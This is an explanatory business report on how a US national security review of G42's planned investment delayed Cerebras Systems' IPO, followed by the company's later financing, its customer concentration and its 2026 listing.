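CFIUS had no say over the IPO itself, so Cerebras could have sold shares to the public in October 2024 while the review of G42's purchase was still open, as long as it disclosed the risk. But investors want certainty, and raising money is harder without it, according to two unnamed people cited in CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on*, a Reuters story from March 2025.

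### Why the shares were hard to value

If G42 completed its purchase, Cerebras would receive $335.0 million but have to issue 22.9 million shares at $14.66 each, however high the market price had risen. If G42 withdrew, Cerebras would get no money and issue no shares. If the government blocked the purchase, Cerebras might owe G42 a substitute for the shares, on terms the companies had not agreed.

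The effect on other shareholders could have been considerable. Suppose Cerebras had 130 million shares, roughly its total before the G42 purchase and the IPO, and that each was worth $30. After G42 bought, each share would be worth:

($30 × 130 million + $335 million) ÷ 152.9 million ≈ $27.70

That is a loss of about 8%. Investors could have allowed for it in the price they offered if they had known the purchase would go ahead.

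What Cerebras might owe G42 was harder to estimate. Cerebras later disclosed that it had valued nearly identical shares at $27.02 in September 2024, the month it published its S-1. At that value, G42's right to buy shares at $14.66 was worth about $282 million. A payment meant to leave G42 as well off as a shareholder could have been about that large, and Cerebras hoped to raise only $750 million to $1 billion.

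The review also threatened the $1.43 billion supply contract, though investors could not have known this from the S-1. To end the review, Cerebras and G42 eventually offered to remove the contract's price and volume commitments. Anyone who had bought shares in October 2024 would have paid partly for orders that G42 no longer had to place.

### From notice to withdrawal

Cerebras and G42 filed their joint notice with CFIUS in July 2024. They later amended it to reflect the switch to non-voting shares, and in September they asked to withdraw it. CFIUS was still considering that request when Cerebras published its S-1 on 30 September.

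Cerebras was due to begin its roadshow early in the week of 14 October, according to Wang, Cherney and Hu of Reuters. The mandatory 15-day wait ended on 15 October, so the company was moving about as fast as the rules allowed. On 8 October the reporters wrote that Cerebras would probably call off the roadshow because of the review. Their unnamed sources still expected CFIUS to approve the deal by the end of the year and said Cerebras would then go ahead with the listing.

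The amended agreement no longer required CFIUS approval, so G42 could have tried to complete the purchase that autumn. It did not, and neither company has publicly explained why. One likely reason is that CFIUS could still have claimed jurisdiction, and the President could then have ordered G42 to sell.

CP24 reported that approval seemed close in late 2024, and that Cerebras executives hoped the incoming Trump administration would readily approve the deal. By 25 March 2025 they were still waiting. The White House had not filled several important posts, including that of the assistant Treasury secretary who oversees CFIUS. The officials in place had the authority to approve the purchase, but several CFIUS lawyers told Reuters that G42's past ties to Huawei made doing so politically risky. Other lawyers thought the administration's mass firings of federal employees had made CFIUS staff more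 cautious. Jim Secreto, a former Treasury and Commerce official, said the staff would naturally want new policymakers to sign off on a high-profile case.

The change of administration can explain only the last two months of the wait. Without a referral to the President, a CFIUS case should take at most 105 days once the committee has accepted the notice. This review would have had to start in mid-December, about five months after the companies filed, to be within that limit in late March. CFIUS may have accepted the notice very late, or the clock may have restarted. Cerebras did not address this in its account of the review.

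CFIUS granted the withdrawal request on 27 March, two days after the Reuters story. The companies were probably close to a settlement when the story appeared.

### What Cerebras meant by "all open issues"

On 31 March Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS (Bloomberg Law, *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO*, 2025). NBC Miami reported that Cerebras had obtained clearance to sell shares to G42. Chief executive Andrew Feldman thanked President Trump and the leaders of G42 and the UAE on LinkedIn. CFIUS did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

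The announcement could have meant that CFIUS had approved the purchase, that it had found the purchase outside its jurisdiction, or that it had let the companies withdraw. Cerebras answered the question more than a year later in a note to the accounts in its final prospectus. There Cerebras described a withdrawal, which CFIUS had granted on the basis of what the companies told it they had agreed in principle:

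- They would remove G42 from the share agreement it had signed alongside other investors. If G42 still wanted the shares, it would buy non-voting stock under a new agreement.
- They would remove the price and volume commitments from the May 2024 supply contract.

Cerebras had not received clearance in the legal sense, because a withdrawal carries no safe harbor. CFIUS could have reviewed the purchase again if G42 had gone through with it. Cerebras also reported no finding on jurisdiction, so its argument about non-voting shares remained untested. The phrase "all open issues" was accurate because nothing was still pending, but it suggested that CFIUS had approved the deal.

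The two promises resemble the conditions that CFIUS imposes when it clears a deal with mitigation. Cerebras did not describe them as such conditions and mentioned no others. CFIUS's confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from checking whether there were any others.

The promise about the supply contract is the best public evidence of what concerned CFIUS. It loosens G42's commercial hold over Cerebras but does not address the diversion of chips or remote access by Chinese users. That hold may have worried the committee in its own right. The promise may also have served a legal purpose, because contracts can give an investor control of a company, and a looser contract made it easier to argue that G42 did not control Cerebras.

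### The share purchase lapses

G42 did not buy shares by the 15 April 2025 deadline, so the companies never signed a new share agreement. In the third quarter they formally removed G42 from the old agreement and canceled the G42 option. They also terminated the entire May 2024 supply contract, which was more than they had told CFIUS they would do.

On price alone, G42's decision makes little sense. Cerebras valued the underlying shares at $30.56 each at the end of 2024, more than twice what G42 would have paid. G42 was giving up a paper gain of:

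22,851,296 × ($30.56 − $14.66) ≈ $363.3 million

The agreement in principle still allowed G42 to buy non-voting shares so, as far as the public record shows, the government had not forbidden the purchase. G42 may have wanted to avoid another review, or to protect its wider dealings with Washington, where the UAE was seeking access to far more chips than Cerebras could supply. Neither company has confirmed either explanation.

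Cerebras had recorded its promise to sell shares below their estimated value as a liability, which grew as the shares gained value. The liability added $401.3 million to the company's reported loss for 2024, most of it from the G42 purchase. When the promise lapsed, Cerebras removed the remaining liability and recorded a non-cash gain of $363.3 million. That gain turned what would have been a loss of about $125.5 million for 2025 into a reported net profit of $237.8 million.

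### Why Cerebras did not list in 2025

Cerebras took nineteen and a half months to go from its public S-1 to its final prospectus, and the CFIUS notice was open for only the first six. The review was almost certainly the main cause of the postponement in October 2024, since Cerebras had already scheduled the roadshow. But the evidence comes largely from anonymous sources, and people close to an IPO may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting weak demand. Because the roadshow never took place, nobody found out how investors would have responded to a company that drew 87% of its revenue from one customer.

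The CFIUS review cannot directly explain the delay in the year after March 2025. NBC Miami noted that only a handful of technology companies had gone public since 2021, as higher interest rates made investors less keen on unprofitable businesses. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had listed the week before Cerebras's announcement, and its shares fell 7% on the day Cerebras made it. A weak market might have justified waiting a few months.

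The outdated S-1 was a more lasting problem. It contained accounts only to June 2024, and Cerebras never updated it, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). It also described a share purchase that had lapsed and a supply contract that the companies had agreed to rewrite. The terms on which the review ended made much of the prospectus obsolete, and so contributed indirectly to the later delay.

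In September 2025 Cerebras also agreed to sell 30.4 million preferred shares privately at $36.23 each, raising $1.1 billion, more than it had expected to raise from the IPO. Funds affiliated with the asset manager Fidelity supplied $700 million of that. The round valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion, including the new money.

Feldman said at the time that the funding would not affect the company's plans to go public. Days later, on 3 October, Cerebras applied to withdraw the S-1, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). The company said in its filing that it did not plan to proceed with the IPO described in those documents. This fits Feldman's remark if Cerebras already intended to start again with a new prospectus, as it soon did.

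Semafor later wrote that Cerebras had pulled its prospectus "amid scrutiny from US regulators". If the scrutiny refers to the CFIUS review, the timing is wrong, because the committee had let the companies withdraw their notice six months earlier.

Nor had Cerebras solved its dependence on Abu Dhabi. Its revenue in 2025 came from a different customer in the same city:

| Customer | 2024 revenue | 2025 revenue |
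|---|---|---|
| G42 | 85%, about $247 million | 24%, about $122 million |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | Under 10%, included below | 62%, about $316 million |
| Everyone else | 15%, about $44 million | 14%, about $71 million |

G42 and the university together supplied 86% of revenue in 2025, slightly more than G42 alone had supplied the year before. Sales billed to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from $7.6 million to $322.2 million. These figures do not measure exports to the UAE, because a billing address does not show where the machines went.

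### What became of G42's stake

In December 2025, G42 seemed to have given up its entire stake in Cerebras. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported on the 22nd that G42 was no longer listed as an investor, and described this as a divestment. Neither company responded to its request for comment. Cerebras had not bought back the 1.44 million shares that G42 acquired in 2021, since the number of shares in that series did not change during 2025. If G42 gave them up, another investor must have taken them.

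At the end of December, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant to buy 1,857,516 non-voting Class N shares at one cent each. G42 gained a new stake by using the warrant in January 2026, paying about $18,600 for shares that Cerebras had valued at $152.4 million. It still appeared to hold them at the end of March, because the number of Class N shares then outstanding equaled G42's plus those of one other known buyer.

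Cerebras is treating the $152.4 million warrant as a reduction in revenue, spread over related sales that could continue until October 2031. Companies account for customer discounts the same way. Cerebras did not describe the warrant as compensation for the lost share purchase, and the notes to its accounts record no compensation payment to G42. It had promised to seek a substitute for the purchase only if the government blocked it.

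At the IPO price of $185, G42's new shares were worth about $344 million. The 22.9 million shares it had declined to buy for $335 million would have been worth $4.2 billion.

Alpha Wave, which had paid the same $14.66 a share in 2024, kept its stake. After the IPO, its funds held 5.6% of Cerebras and 6.5% of the votes. About two-thirds of those shares belonged to the fund it ran jointly with Lunate of Abu Dhabi, so Emirati capital remained among Cerebras's larger sources of investment even without G42's planned purchase.

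### The 2026 listing

Cerebras filed confidentially for an IPO a second time, and people familiar with the plans expected it to raise about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). It filed publicly on 17 April. The offering in May raised $5.55 billion, five times as much as the private round eight months earlier, while selling slightly fewer shares. At $185 a share, the company was worth about $39.8 billion, excluding employees' options and customers' warrants.

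The biggest change since the first attempt was in Cerebras's order book. In December 2025 OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity over several years, in a deal that Cerebras valued at more than $20 billion. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion to help build the capacity. In March 2026 Amazon Web Services signed a term sheet to install Cerebras machines in its data centers. Parts of the term sheet were binding, but the companies still had to negotiate the final agreements.

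These contracts were likely to reduce Cerebras's reliance on Abu Dhabi, but had not yet done so when the company listed. OpenAI contributed no revenue in 2025. At the end of that year Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, much of it from OpenAI, and expected to earn only about 15% of it by the end of 2027. Investors would still depend on one large buyer as the OpenAI revenue arrived, and OpenAI can cancel some or all of its agreement if Cerebras delivers late.

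Like the G42 deal that CFIUS reviewed, the OpenAI deal gives a customer a stake in Cerebras. OpenAI received a warrant for up to 33.4 million non-voting shares, most of which it earns as Cerebras delivers computing capacity. That is more stock than G42 had agreed to buy, and OpenAI pays almost nothing for it. CFIUS reviews only foreign investors, so OpenAI, as an American company, could take the stake without filing a notice.

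By then Cerebras described the CFIUS review in its accounts as a closed matter and did not mention the committee in its summary of the main risks to investors. That summary did include the possible loss of G42, the university, OpenAI or Amazon as customers, and the need for export licenses.

### How a US official has cited Cerebras

Cerebras is now cited in Washington as an argument for Emirati investment. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who had defended G42's chip approvals before Congress, told lawmakers that the Emiratis had brought Cerebras back almost from the dead and that it was now a jewel of American technology. The remark appears in Al Bayan's *كيف حول الاستثمار الإماراتي شركة خاسرة إلى جوهرة تكنولوجية في أمريكا؟* (2026), an Arabic article on how Emirati investment turned the loss-making company around.

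Cerebras's accounts support much of the story. In 2022, before G42 became a customer, Cerebras lost $177.7 million on revenue of $24.6 million. It cut staff that year and again in early 2023. G42's orders then produced most of Cerebras's growth, and G42's $300 million prepayment in 2024 financed its manufacturing. But G42 provided this help as a customer. It had invested $40 million as a shareholder in 2021, and Cerebras never received the $335 million investment that CFIUS spent months reviewing.
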